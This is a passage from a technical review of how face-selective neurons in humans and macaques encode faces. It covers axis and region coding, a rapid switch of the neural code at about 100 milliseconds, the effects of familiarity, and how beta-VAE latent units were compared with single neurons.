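Cao and colleagues also report that the axis model explained 63 percent of the variance in the fusiform gyrus, compared with 17 percent for a model that knew only each object's category. The gap persisted when they controlled for the number of features and categories. But the 63 percent is hard to accept as a measure of axis coding, because it averages all 201 responsive fusiform sites, fewer than half of which had passed the test, and barely varied between sites (the standard deviation was about 4 percentage points). If the model fits sites without a detectable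 axis almost as well as sites with one, much of the fit probably comes from the flexibility of the regression. The share of sites that beat shuffled data is more convincing evidence of axis coding.

Averaging over neurons weakens the evidence further. If every neuron near an electrode contact is an axis cell, their average response follows the average of their axes, but an average response that follows an axis doesn't imply that the individual neurons do. For example, a site with many neurons that respond to particular animals, a few that respond to plants and hardly any that respond to tools would respond more strongly to more animate objects, even if none of its neurons followed animacy. The human recordings therefore show that the responses of small patches of cortex vary gradually along directions in a feature space, but they cannot replace the single-cell tests in monkeys.

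The preferred directions differed somewhat from those in monkeys. Cao and colleagues compared each site's axis with the leading components of their own image features, which they identified as natural versus artificial, spiky versus stubby, and inanimate versus animate. Among the fusiform sites with axes, 60 percent aligned best with the natural–artificial component and 28 percent with animacy. Only 12 percent aligned best with the spiky–stubby component, although it is one of the two main dimensions of the monkey map. Species may explain the difference, but the studies also differed in their images, networks and scale of recording.

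Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, scanned people while they looked at 24 realistic animated faces. In the fusiform face area, a model with S-shaped ramps in face space explained the data better than one with exemplar tuning. But a model made of Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a given orientation and size and are not specific to faces, did about as well as the ramp model. Both needed an added step to simulate how fMRI averages over neurons with different tuning.

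### From axes to regions

The code looks different deeper in the temporal lobe. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues recorded single neurons while patients looked at ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons that fired often enough to analyse, 155 responded selectively to particular people. Fifty-three of these responded to only one person, and the other 102 responded to an average of about 2.5 people each.

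To find out what those people had in common, Cao, Wang and colleagues ran the photographs through a face-recognition network and used its activity to arrange them on a two-dimensional map, with a method designed to keep similar faces close together. They weighted each photograph's place on the map by the neuron's firing rate, smoothed the result and compared it with a thousand maps made from shuffled responses. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the preferred people fell within a single region of the map, meaning that they looked alike, for example in eye shape or skin tone. Such a region covered between 2 and 10 percent of the map, and its position predicted how the neuron would respond to new faces.

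Region coding is much closer to an exemplar code than to an axis code, since the neuron's firing rate is high within a neighbourhood and falls off in every direction. A region-coding neuron prefers faces that resemble each other, unlike a sparse AM cell, whose preferred faces may look quite different from one another.

The contrast is less sharp with celebrity photographs than it would be with randomly generated faces. Gender and skin tone shaped much of the map, so an axis cell that followed either property and had a high threshold could also prefer a cluster at the edge. The map also distorts distances, although Cao, Wang and colleagues obtained the same results with the full set of network features. Visual similarity is hard to separate from conceptual association, because people who look alike are often connected in other ways. Of 62 neurons the researchers classified by both criteria,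 16 followed visual similarity alone, 6 followed conceptual association alone, 21 followed both and 19 followed neither.

In their 2026 study, Cao, Zhang and colleagues propose how axis cells could provide the input to region-coding neurons. They ran PCA on the axes they had measured in ventral temporal cortex, which gave them a space whose coordinates came from brain responses. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded to objects that lay close together in that space. In principle, a neuron that fires only when several axis cells are all near particular rates would respond to a bounded region of their shared space, even though none of its inputs does. Region-coding neurons are therefore a plausible intermediate step between the face patches and the cells that identify individuals. The evidence for this link is still indirect, because it comes from comparing responses and from signals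 that vary together in the two areas. Nobody has traced the wiring from particular axis cells to a particular region-coding neuron.

### What a good fit can tell apart

These studies took their features from landmarks, 3D models and several kinds of network, and many of these features fit the neural responses reasonably well. One reason is that regression fits equally well with feature sets that are linear transforms of each other.

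Take the cell from the earlier examples that fires at 10 + 4 × (eye distance) + 3 × (face width), and describe faces by two other numbers, the sum and the difference of eye distance and width. The face (2, 1) becomes (3, 1). The same cell now fires at

10 + 3.5 × (sum) + 0.5 × (difference) = 10 + 10.5 + 0.5 = 21

which is the rate it had before. The two descriptions agree in this way for every face. In general, if one list of features g equals Mf, where f is another list and M is a matrix that can be inverted, then any weighted sum of f is also a weighted sum of g, and the two sets earn the same score on every cell.

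Real feature sets are rarely exact transforms of one another, but they can come close. If a weighted sum of network features reproduces 95 percent of the variance along any direction of the shape and appearance space, a cell that follows an axis in that space would score only 5 percent lower under the network features, or about three points out of 57. An experiment with enough cells might detect that difference, but the result would be weak evidence about whether the brain computes anything like landmarks.

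A clear difference in scores means more, and it can have several causes. One space may lack information that the cell uses, as the face-identification networks lacked information about lighting, or the relationship between the spaces may be nonlinear, as it is between pixels and shape. When limited data makes it necessary to reduce a space by PCA, the scaling of features can also cause a difference, because PCA keeps whatever varies most. Multiplying one feature by ten can decide whether it is kept, although the full space contains the same information either way.

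How models rank can depend on the test images. The active appearance model tied with CORnet-Z on some image sets and beat it on others. If every photograph has the same lighting, a model that discards lighting performs no worse for it. Features that vary together in ordinary faces can also stand in for each other, so distinguishing them requires faces in which they vary independently.

The problem goes beyond faces. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (2021) compared nine network architectures with human brain responses to objects, before and after training and with and without adjusting the weight on each feature. After training and reweighting, all nine predicted the responses well, so good predictions are weak evidence for any one architecture.

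One remedy is to allow less freedom in the fit. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes setting the limit by comparing individuals with each other. Two individuals never have identical neurons, so predicting one's responses from the other's already requires some transformation. The method finds the narrowest class of transformations that does this accurately for a given brain area, then restricts models to the same class. In tests on simulated networks, mice and people, it predicted neural activity accurately, aligned the same area across individuals and still distinguished different areas. It could also identify the kind of nonlinearity that neurons apply to their inputs. Applied to AM, it might separate feature spaces that predict its responses equally well under ordinary regression.

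A much stricter comparison allows each neuron only a single model unit. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021) argues that the usual measures of explained variance are insensitive to the form of a representation. In its one-to-one comparison, the beta-VAE matches the neurons better than the active appearance model does, although the active appearance model did better when regression could combine all the features.

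## How axes change with time, stimulus category and familiarity

Most single-cell studies so far have counted a cell's spikes over a fifth or a quarter of a second. If the cell responds to different features early and late in that window, the count combines several codes, and the result can look like an ordinary axis.

### What a long count adds up

Suppose a cell follows some axis at every moment, but not always the same one. Divide the counting window into short slices, and let the cell fire c(k) + w(k)·s spikes in slice k when the face s is on the screen. The total count is then

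N = [c(1) + c(2) + …] + [w(1) + w(2) + …]·s

The total response is again a constant plus a dot product, so it follows an axis exactly, and that axis is the sum of the momentary axes. The total rises linearly along this axis and stays constant in directions orthogonal to it (the null space), however much the momentary axes turned.

For example, a cell's response might depend on the roundness of a face's outline and the distance between the eyes, both measured in steps from the average. In the first half of the window, its response is 10 + 4 × roundness. In the second half, it is 10 − 4 × roundness + 3 × eye distance.

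| Face (roundness, eye distance) | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| (−1, 0) | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| (0, −1) | 10 | 7 | 17 |

The total is 20 + 3 × eye distance. Someone who had only the totals would conclude that the cell responds to eye distance but not to roundness, although roundness affects its firing more than eye distance does in both halves of the response. The faces (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would seem to be metamers, since each evokes 20 spikes in total, but their spike counts differ in each half.

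### Axes in slices of 20 milliseconds

To remedy this, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate axis to the spikes in each position of a sliding 20-millisecond window in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*. In Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, Shi compares a cell's axis to a ruler, and the method to checking the ruler every 20 milliseconds.

Short windows contain few spikes. A cell firing at 20 spikes per second produces an average of five in 250 milliseconds but 0.4 in 20 milliseconds. To make up for this, Shi and colleagues fitted the axes to 1,425 faces and, in one monkey, showed each face about ten times. That would give such a cell about 5,700 spikes in each 20-millisecond window, or 95 for each of the 60 features they used to describe a face. Schwartz and colleagues suggest 100 spikes per dimension.

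Cosine similarity measures how closely two axes point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The cell in the table has the axis (4, 0) in the first half and (−4, 3) in the second, which gives −16 / (4 × 5) = −0.8. Independent noise in the spike counts pushes the similarity towards zero, because a badly estimated axis points in a partly random direction. A drop from a high value to zero could therefore reflect either noise or a real change in the axis, but this kind of noise cannot explain a similarity that is clearly negative across many cells.

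### One code for faces and objects, or two

Shi and colleagues tried to settle a dispute over whether face cells have their own code. On the domain-general view, face cells use the same code as the rest of inferotemporal cortex and differ from other cells only in that their axes in object space point towards faces.

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for this view in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*. They recorded from cells in and around macaque face patches while showing the monkeys hundreds of objects. The cells' responses to non-face objects were graded and predicted how strongly each cell preferred faces. These responses also provided information about a cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not. Features from networks trained on general objects could account for the relationship between non-face responses and face preference, but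 colour and simple measures of shape could not. They concluded that a face cell is best understood by its direction in a general object space, and that showing it only faces gives an incomplete description of its tuning.

Other experiments also suggest that face cells respond to features that are not unique to faces. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) used pictures of everyday objects in which people see a face. Face cells responded selectively to these pictures, mainly because of the parts that people see as eyes, which in isolation are just object parts. The responses did not require a face-like arrangement of these parts and did not match human ratings of how face-like each picture was.

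According to the domain-specific view, the brain processes faces differently from other objects. People distinguish the parts of a face best when they see them in a whole, upright face, so researchers proposed a gate that allows detailed analysis only after an image has been identified as a face. Electrically stimulating face patches also distorts what an animal or person sees when looking at a face, but not when looking at other objects.

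An axis fitted to a cell's responses to chairs, fruit and animals should match one fitted to its responses to faces if the code is general, and differ from it if the code is specific to faces.

Vinken and colleagues' result is somewhat compatible with both, because it mainly concerns how strongly a cell prefers faces to other things. A cell can prefer faces because they are round and animate, and still respond more to one face than another because of features that objects such as chairs lack.

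### The recordings

Shi and colleagues recorded from ML and AM in three male macaques, using the long silicon probes that Trautmann and colleagues describe. The main image set contained 1,525 photographs of real human faces and 1,392 pictures of isolated objects, all in greyscale. Each image appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a gap of the same length.

They described faces and objects in the same coordinates, which were 60 principal components of the activity in a late layer of AlexNet. They then used linear regression to fit two axes to each cell, an object axis from its responses to objects and a face axis from its responses to faces.

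They restricted the main analyses to units that preferred faces and for which both axes predicted at least some of the variance in responses to images left out of the fit:

| Monkey | Patch | Units recorded | Units analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ML | 563 | 151 |
| A | AM | 248 | 76 |
| J | ML | 467 | 131 |
| M | AM | 353 | 84 |

About a quarter to a third of the units qualified. The proportion is low partly because the probes pick up many weakly responding cells and often extend beyond the edge of a patch. But the selection also means the results describe cells that an axis model already fits reasonably well, so they cannot show how common such cells are.

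Shi and colleagues first analysed responses over a long window, from 50 to 220 milliseconds. The object axes of the 151 ML cells mostly pointed towards the quarter of object space where faces lie, as the domain-general view predicts, but the face axes of the same cells pointed in many directions. Cells' weights for objects and for faces were barely correlated on the first component (0.16) or the second (−0.07). A cell's face axis explained none of the variance in its responses to objects, and its object axis explained none in its responses to faces. In one cell, the object axis predicted responses to objects well (R² = 0.62) and the face axis predicted responses to faces well (R² = 0.54), yet the two axes pointed in opposite directions on the first two components.

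Extrapolation alone does not explain the mismatch between the real cells' face and object axes. Faces occupy a small part of object space, so a regression trained on objects has to extrapolate to reach them, and it could fail even for a cell with only one axis. To check, Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on 126 face-selective units of AlexNet, which follow a single axis in this space by construction. Despite the extrapolation, these units' face and object axes were correlated.

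### The switch at 100 milliseconds

Over the long window, the results seem to favor the domain-specific view. In the 20-millisecond windows, however, the face and object axes of ML cells pointed in similar directions between 50 and 100 milliseconds, and their similarity became negative only after about 100 milliseconds. The object axis barely changed after 60 milliseconds, whereas the face axis did not settle until 118 milliseconds.

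The change was largely a reversal. Early on, a typical cell fired most to the faces that lay furthest in the direction that separates faces from other objects. A few tens of milliseconds later, it fired least to those same faces. Sixty-two percent of the ML cells clearly reversed in this way on the first two components of object space, and the most face-selective cells diverged most. AM cells went through a similar sequence somewhat later, and 57 percent of them reversed. (In AM, the two axes also briefly realigned at about 160 milliseconds, which did not happen in ML.)

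This explains much of the result from the long window. The early and late face axes partly cancel, as in the toy example, and what remains is largely unrelated to the object axis. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Shahab Bakhtiari of the Université de Montréal, who did not take part in the work, says that Vinken and colleagues and their opponents may both have been right about different parts of the response.

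Shi and colleagues report that the switch takes less than 20 milliseconds. That is about as short as their method can measure, since a 20-millisecond window that straddles the switch mixes the two codes. In the clearest comparison, the axes in a window ending at 100 milliseconds are very different from those in a window starting at 120. Shi and colleagues call the switch concerted because the cells changed at about the same time.

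For pictures of non-face objects, the cells as a population kept following the same object axis for as long as they responded, although individual cells sometimes switched.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the early code, before the reversal, serves to detect faces and the later code serves to tell them apart. Nearly all faces share the features that distinguish a face from a chair, so continuing to signal those features adds little once the cells have signalled that a face is present. Reversing the response to them in effect subtracts what faces have in common. The late suppression of responses to average faces that Koyano and colleagues reported may be part of the same process.

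### New tuning to finer features

A reversal alone would not give the population any new information. If every cell changed the sign of its weights, a decoder could change the sign of its own and recover the same information. To improve discrimination, the cells must also begin to encode features they did not encode earlier.

Object space is too coarse to show such features, so Shi and colleagues built a second space from AlexNet's responses to faces alone. On the leading components of this face space, the cells' weights at 80–100 milliseconds were negatively correlated with their weights at 120–140 milliseconds. On components 6 to 60, the early weights did not predict the later ones, apart from a slight tendency towards the opposite sign. The weights then remained highly similar between 120–140 and 160–180 milliseconds.

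To isolate each cell's new tuning, the researchers split its late axis into one part along its early axis and another at right angles to it. In the toy example, the late axis (−4, 3) splits into (−4, 0), which is the reversal, and (0, 3), which is new tuning to eye distance. They then generated faces that varied only along the new part. For one cell, these ranged from light-skinned, masculine faces with sharp chins and close-set eyes to darker, feminine faces with round chins and eyes further apart. This cell's new axis therefore still combined several features that people would name separately.

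The population response also became more complex. Explaining 90 percent of its variance took 79 principal components at 80 to 100 milliseconds and 91 at 120 to 140 milliseconds. This increase is weaker evidence than the change in the axes, because noisier responses also need more components, and firing had passed its peak by the second window.

### Does the later code identify faces better?

Shi and colleagues reconstructed faces from the early, late or combined responses of 332 ML and 154 AM cells. All three versions used time windows of the same total length, so none benefited from counting spikes for longer. Reconstructions from the late and combined responses were reasonably good, and those from the early responses were worse.

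A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and vice versa. The toy cell shows why. In the first half, subtracting 10 from the count and dividing by 4 recovers roundness. For the face (1, 0), this gives (14 − 10) / 4 = 1, which is correct. In the second half, the same rule gives (6 − 10) / 4 = −1, a face whose outline departs from the average in the opposite direction.

Shi and colleagues used a face-recognition network to compare three reconstructions of each face, made from early, late and combined responses, with the best picture their image generator could make of that face. The reconstruction from early responses was most often the closest when they used few cells, and those from late and combined responses were when they used many. This score only ranks the three windows against each other and, unlike Chang and Tsao's test with 40 faces, does not give the chance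 of picking out the right person.

The crossover makes sense if early axes are similar across cells and concentrated on the few components along which faces vary most. A handful of cells then measure those components well, but additional cells mostly repeat the measurement. Late axes are more varied, so each additional cell is more likely to add new information. Simulated cells with these two kinds of tuning produced the same crossover.

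Reversed tuning to the leading components might still have caused some of the late improvement. Shi and colleagues tested this with 2,000 synthetic faces from the 50-dimensional space of 2017. They restricted the first five shape and first five appearance components to five fixed combinations, with 400 faces for each, so the faces differed mostly in the finer components. The population's responses still separated the faces better at later times, which suggests that the new tuning contributes to the improvement.

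The monkeys only had to look at a spot while the images appeared, so the results don't show that they detected faces first and identified them afterwards. Johannes Fahrenfort of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam told The Transmitter that the switch could also reflect a change in perceptual organization or in conscious experience. Shi replied that these may be descriptions of the same event at different levels. The planned follow-up, in which monkeys report what they see in ambiguous pictures, should help connect the switch to perception.

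### Simpler explanations

A cell's apparent axis could reverse without any change in what the cell computes. For instance, weaker responses tend to arrive later, so faces that drive a cell poorly might still be evoking spikes after the response to the most effective faces has died down, briefly reversing the ranking of faces. If this were the whole explanation, the axis should not reverse among faces that drive the cell well. But when Shi and colleagues split the faces into halves by each cell's early response and fitted axes to the more effective half alone, the early and late axes were still negatively correlated.

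Although these cells respond most to faces, strong firing alone did not trigger the change. The 100 most effective objects evoked 1.29 times the average response of the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces caused a switch. Pictures of bodies without faces also drove the cells more strongly than some faces did, without causing a switch. Some degraded faces evoked weak responses and still triggered it.

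Simulated fatigue after the first burst of spikes did not reproduce the switch. When Shi and colleagues modeled fatigue as a raised firing threshold in model cells with a single axis, the axes before and after remained highly correlated. Neither differences in fineness of detail between the face and object pictures nor presenting them in separate blocks explained the switch. Features from a network trained on faces rather than objects gave similar results, so the effect does not depend on AlexNet's features.

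The ranking of cells by firing rate reverses along with their axes, so a single image can be used to test for the switch. Shi and colleagues correlated the population's response at 60 to 80 milliseconds with its response at 100 to 120. A negative correlation means that the cells that fired most at first tended to fire least later. Human and monkey faces reliably produced this reversal, dog faces did so inconsistently, and objects with illusory faces had a weaker effect. Sharma and colleagues found that face cells respond selectively to illusory faces, so a selective response to an image evidently does not guarantee a strong switch in code.

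The switch may not be unique to faces. Many cells outside the face patches also changed their axes for the kind of image they preferred, though usually less strongly and less consistently.

### Local circuits or feedback

If no property of a single cell explains the switch, other cells must cause it. They could be neighbours in the same patch or cells in a more advanced area that send signals back.

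Shi and colleagues favour a local origin, mainly because ML switches before AM. If ML got the new code from AM, AM would switch first. They also trained a small recurrent network of 100 interconnected units to reverse a pattern of activity, and found that a simple form of lateral inhibition, in which active cells suppress other cells around them, can do this. The result shows that such a circuit could work, but because they trained the network to produce a reversal, it doesn't show that the face patches contain one.

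The timing argument rules out only feedback that depends on AM having already switched. AM could still influence ML before it switches, for example by sending back an early signal that a face is present, and so could other areas. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* concludes from recordings at several stages that their changing responses fit a hierarchy of error signals. In such models, feedback often carries a prediction, and later firing reflects the error in that prediction. The study also found that cells in the posterior inferotemporal cortex could at first respond about as strongly to misplaced face parts as to a normal face, which is consistent with an early code based on general features. Tsao told The Transmitter that initial findings point to local circuits but that her group doesn't have "clinching evidence". A more direct test would be to reversibly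 silence the areas that send feedback to ML and check whether ML still switches.

Either origin is a problem for the standard network models of these cells. A feedforward network such as AlexNet gives each unit one value per image, so the unit has no separate early and late responses. Grace Lindsay of New York University, who was not involved in the research, argues that neuroscientists should give up the strict idea of tuning as a fixed response to particular stimuli.

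### Familiar faces leave the axis

These experiments used unfamiliar faces. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, She, Benna and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to a cell's axis when the monkey knows the face. They recorded from AM and from two patches further along the system, one in the perirhinal cortex (PR), a region important for visual memory, and one at the tip of the temporal lobe (TP).

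The monkeys saw 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces mixed with 36 familiar ones. Nine of the familiar faces belonged to animals they knew in person, and they had seen the rest in pictures and videos every day for at least a month. Given a choice, they looked longer at unfamiliar faces, which confirmed that they treated the familiar ones as known.

For unfamiliar faces, cells in all three patches had ramp-shaped tuning along a preferred axis. In AM and PR, responses to familiar faces did not follow these ramps. The familiar face that evoked a cell's strongest response often lay in the middle of the ramp instead of at its upper end. An overall increase or decrease in the cell's responses can't explain this, because it would not change which faces evoke stronger responses than others.

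Liang She and colleagues then fitted a separate axis to the 36 familiar faces. An axis estimated from so few faces is noisy, so it would differ from one based on 964 unfamiliar faces even if familiarity had no effect. They therefore fitted another axis to 36 unfamiliar faces left out of the large set, and compared both axes with the one for the other 964. The familiar axis differed more from the large-set axis than the unfamiliar one did in AM and PR, but not in TP when they used the whole response. They found the same result with 30 familiar and 30 unfamiliar faces whose features were closely matched. Low-contrast faces, which should weaken responses without changing what the cells respond to, did not shift the axis.

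Measured with a moving time window, the familiar and unfamiliar axes started out similar and then diverged. In AM they diverged from 105 milliseconds, 10 to 20 milliseconds after the average response to faces had risen above its resting level. In PR they diverged from 155 milliseconds according to the paper's text, but 175 according to a figure legend. A small difference also appeared in TP at 255 milliseconds. The switch from detecting to discriminating faces does not explain these differences, because it affects unfamiliar faces too and would also produce differences between unfamiliar sets.

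The coding of familiar faces seems to depart gradually from that of unfamiliar ones. A decoder trained on unfamiliar faces could reconstruct familiar faces from responses at 120 to 170 milliseconds, but reconstructed them poorly from responses at 220 to 270 milliseconds.

### What the change may have to do with memory

Cells in inferotemporal cortex tend to fire less to images the animal has seen before, so neuroscientists have often looked for visual memory in the strength of responses. Meyer and Rust (2018), in *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex*, tested this idea while two monkeys judged whether they had seen an image before. A sum of spikes that weighted cells differently predicted the monkeys' forgetting better than the total number of spikes did. Memory was reflected in reduced firing, mainly in the most sensitive cells.

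She and colleagues also found that the effect of familiarity on total firing differed between experiments. In the first experiment, where familiar images outnumbered unfamiliar ones by about two to one, familiar faces evoked weaker responses than unfamiliar ones. In the experiment with 36 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar faces, familiar faces evoked stronger responses, even when the comparison used the same pictures. She and colleagues suspect that rarity made the familiar faces more surprising. The axis changed in both experiments, so they consider that change a more reliable sign of memory than total firing.

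Another signal of familiarity appears earlier. A decoder could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar faces after 95 milliseconds in AM and 105 in PR, while the cells still used the same axes for both. In PR this was before the average firing rates differed. The signal arises because familiarity raises the constант in some cells and lowers it in others. Suppose two cells both fire at 10 + 4 × roundness, and familiarity adds 2 spikes to the first and subtracts 2 from the second. Their average rate stays the same and their sum still gives the roundness of any face, but the difference between them rises from 0 to 4 when the face is familiar.

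PR seemed a likely source of the memory signals in AM because it sends AM strong feedback. She and colleagues silenced PR with the drug muscimol while recording from 85 AM cells. Many cells' firing rates rose or fell, but the familiar and unfamiliar axes still diverged, and decoding of familiarity and facial features was unaffected. ML cells also had different axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces. She and colleagues therefore suggested that the change arises within inferotemporal cortex and that the whole face-processing network stores memories of faces. The experiment rules out PR as a necessary source, but it does not rule out all the other areas that send signals to AM.

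Their explanation of the change's purpose is more speculative. A recurrent network can store memories as stable patterns of activity, called attractors, and restore a whole pattern from a noisy or partial cue. An axis code limits how many memories such a network can hold, because its patterns all lie in a space with few dimensions and capacity grows only with the number of dimensions. Small nonlinear distortions of the patterns can make capacity grow with the number of neurons instead. A separate late code for familiar faces could let the same cells help recall a known face without distorting how they first represent the face on the screen.

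The recordings do not test this account directly. The monkeys were better at identifying familiar faces, but no experiment changed the late code to see whether recognition got worse. It is also unclear whether the code for familiar faces is really linear, as the term "axis" implies. Familiar axes explained responses to familiar faces as well as unfamiliar axes explained responses to an equal number of unfamiliar faces. But with 36 faces and 20 features, a linear fit may be only the best available summary of a partly nonlinear code, as the attractor hypothesis would suggest.

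### What remains of the 2017 account

Chang and Tsao claimed that each face cell's firing rate is proportional to a face's projection onto a single axis. This proportionality holds up well within one short time window and one image category, where a weighted sum of features still predicts many of these cells' responses to new images. Linear fits to spike counts from long windows also remain valid descriptions of those counts, because summing linear codes over time gives another linear code.

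A single axis cannot describe a cell's responses, because the cell can follow one direction for objects and another for faces, reverse its preference between 80 and 140 milliseconds, and depart from its usual axis for a face the monkey knows. Tsao, who helped establish the earlier single-axis account, told Caltech that the speed and completeness of the change were "still a little hard for me to accept".

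This also affects the metamers, because two faces that evoke the same total count may do so with different timing, as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) do in the toy cell. Total counts alone cannot rule this out. But a cell that follows one axis early and another late is insensitive to at least 48 of the 50 dimensions of face space in both periods. It therefore has a very large number of metamers that match at every moment, so the argument against detectors for particular individuals still holds.

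A description of which features a cell follows must specify the time window. In the toy example, the early axis lies along roundness, the late axis mixes roundness with eye distance, and the axis computed from the total spike count lies along eye distance alone. A neuron can thus appear to carry one meaningful factor when spikes are counted over a long window, even if it did not carry that factor by itself at any moment.

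## The match between single neurons and beta-VAE latent units

Ordinary regression predicts a neuron's responses equally well from a set of features or a rotated version of that set, so it can't show whether the neuron follows one meaningful factor. Testing this requires choosing candidate factors without reference to the neurons, then matching each neuron to a single factor. Irina Higgins, Le Chang and colleagues (2021) took their candidate factors from a beta-VAE, an artificial network that learns to describe images with a few numbers. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, they report that single AM neurons match single units of this network more closely than they match single features of any other model tested.

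### From autoencoder to beta-VAE

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together to copy an image. The encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the latent units, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that list. Training reduces the squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy. Different ways of writing the list can meet this objective equally well, because the encoder could mix its latent units together and the decoder could undo the mixing without making the copies worse.

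A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to the list. For each image, the encoder gives every latent unit a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the bell curve with those values. Training also penalizes the encoder for bell curves that differ from the unit Gaussian, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For one unit and one image it is

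KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A unit that ignores the image has mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 1 for every image, and its penalty, the KL divergence, is zero. If the encoder gives a unit μ = 1 and σ = 0.2 for some image, the penalty is ½(1 + 0.04 − 1 + 3.22), or 1.63 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat each latent unit as a noisy channel, so the average KL divergence is an upper limit on the information about the image that the channel can carry.

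Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, multiplied this penalty by an adjustable number, β. Training a beta-VAE maximizes

log p(x|z) − β × KL

averaged over images and random draws. Here x is the image, z is the list of latent values, and KL is the sum of the penalties for all the units. The first part, the reconstruction term, is higher the more probable the decoder makes the original image. With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. They derived the formula by looking for the best reconstruction that keeps the KL divergence below a fixed limit, so β works as a price per nat.

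### What raising beta does

A simplified linear case shows the effect. Suppose images vary in three independent factors, and each factor has one latent unit to itself. Let v be the variance a factor contributes to the image, measured relative to the noise that the decoder allows for, and let s be the share of the unit's variance that is noise. The reconstruction term then loses vs/2, and the average KL divergence is −½ ln s. The total cost,

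vs/2 − (β/2) ln s

is lowest when s = β/v. If β is larger than v, the information isn't worth its price, and the unit carries only noise.

| Variance from the factor | Noise share at β = 1 | Noise share at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% (unit silent) |

Raising β therefore makes every unit noisier and silences the units whose factors matter least to the picture, so the copies get worse. Burgess and colleagues saw factors being dropped and added in this way with images of simple white shapes. They gave a simplified network the true factors and increased the information it could pass on from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. The network used only the shape's position below 5 nats, added size at about 6 nats, and added the type of shape and its rotation later.

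The penalty can also align latent units with the factors, because the encoder adds noise to each unit independently. At β = 1, the factor with variance 10 needs a more precise unit than the factor with variance 2. Two units that each follow one factor provide this with a penalty of 1.50 nats. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, so that each unit carries an equal mixture, both factors receive the same amount of noise, and achieving the same reconstruction error raises the penalty to 1.79 nats. Burgess and colleagues proposed this difference as a main reason why beta-VAE units line up with factors. The difference depends on the factors mattering unequally. If both had a variance of 10, the penalty would be the same for every rotation.

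In a linear model, this pressure favours the directions PCA would find. The encoder and decoder of a beta-VAE are nonlinear, so a latent unit can follow something like the height of an eyebrow, which no weighted sum of pixels can. Burgess and colleagues trained networks on pictures of a blurred spot in different places. An ordinary VAE spread the spot's horizontal and vertical position over four latent units, whereas a network with β = 150 used two.

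Disentanglement scores usually peak at an intermediate β and collapse at higher values, according to Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*. They trace the collapse to latent units that no longer carry information about the factors. How high β can be before it does harm depends on the data. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), networks with ten latent units did better with the beta-VAE objective than with the ordinary VAE objective on images that had five or six factors, but worse on images that had seven to ten.

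### Training 400 networks

Higgins, Chang and colleagues reused recordings that Chang, Egger and colleagues had made when comparing models of AM. The recordings covered the responses of 159 neurons in two macaques to 2,100 photographs of real faces. The photographs were grey, frontal and evenly lit, without beards, hats or strong expressions. This uniformity makes it easier for a network to separate the factors by which the faces differ, but it excludes much of the variation in real faces. Spikes were counted from 50 to 350 milliseconds after each face appeared, so any match is with a neuron's summed response over that period rather than its axis at one moment.

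The encoder had four convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and 50 latent units, and the decoder had the same layers in reverse. The training set also contained 2,100 faces, but 62 of the faces that the monkeys had seen were replaced with others. The networks were trained on mirror images of the photographs, so their training images were never identical to the pictures that the monkeys saw.

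The outcome of training depends on β and on the random numbers a network starts from, so Higgins, Chang and colleagues trained 400 beta-VAEs, using ten random starts for each of 40 values of β between 0.5 and 20. They kept the 51 with the most disentangled latent units.

Nobody had labelled the true factors in the photographs, so the researchers measured disentanglement with a score that needs no labels, from *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and Saraiva, 2019). The score assumes that well-disentangled networks find the same factors whatever their random start, although the order of the units may differ, a unit may run from old to young instead of young to old, and some networks may miss a factor. Entangled networks can mix the factors in countless ways, so two of them are unlikely to agree.

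The score compares pairs of networks that have the same β. For each informative unit in one network, it divides the square of the largest absolute correlation with any unit in the other network by the sum of all the absolute correlations. Correlations of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.81/1 = 0.81, while three correlations of 0.5 give 0.25/1.5 = 0.17. The method averages these values within each pair, and a network's final score is the median over its nine pairings. Duan and colleagues tested the method on 5,400 networks of six types and found that it performed about as well as methods that use labels.

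This selection used no neural data, so it could not favour networks for resembling the neurons. A second filter removed models that predicted the neurons' responses unusually badly, but it excluded none of the 51 beta-VAEs.

### Scoring a one-to-one match

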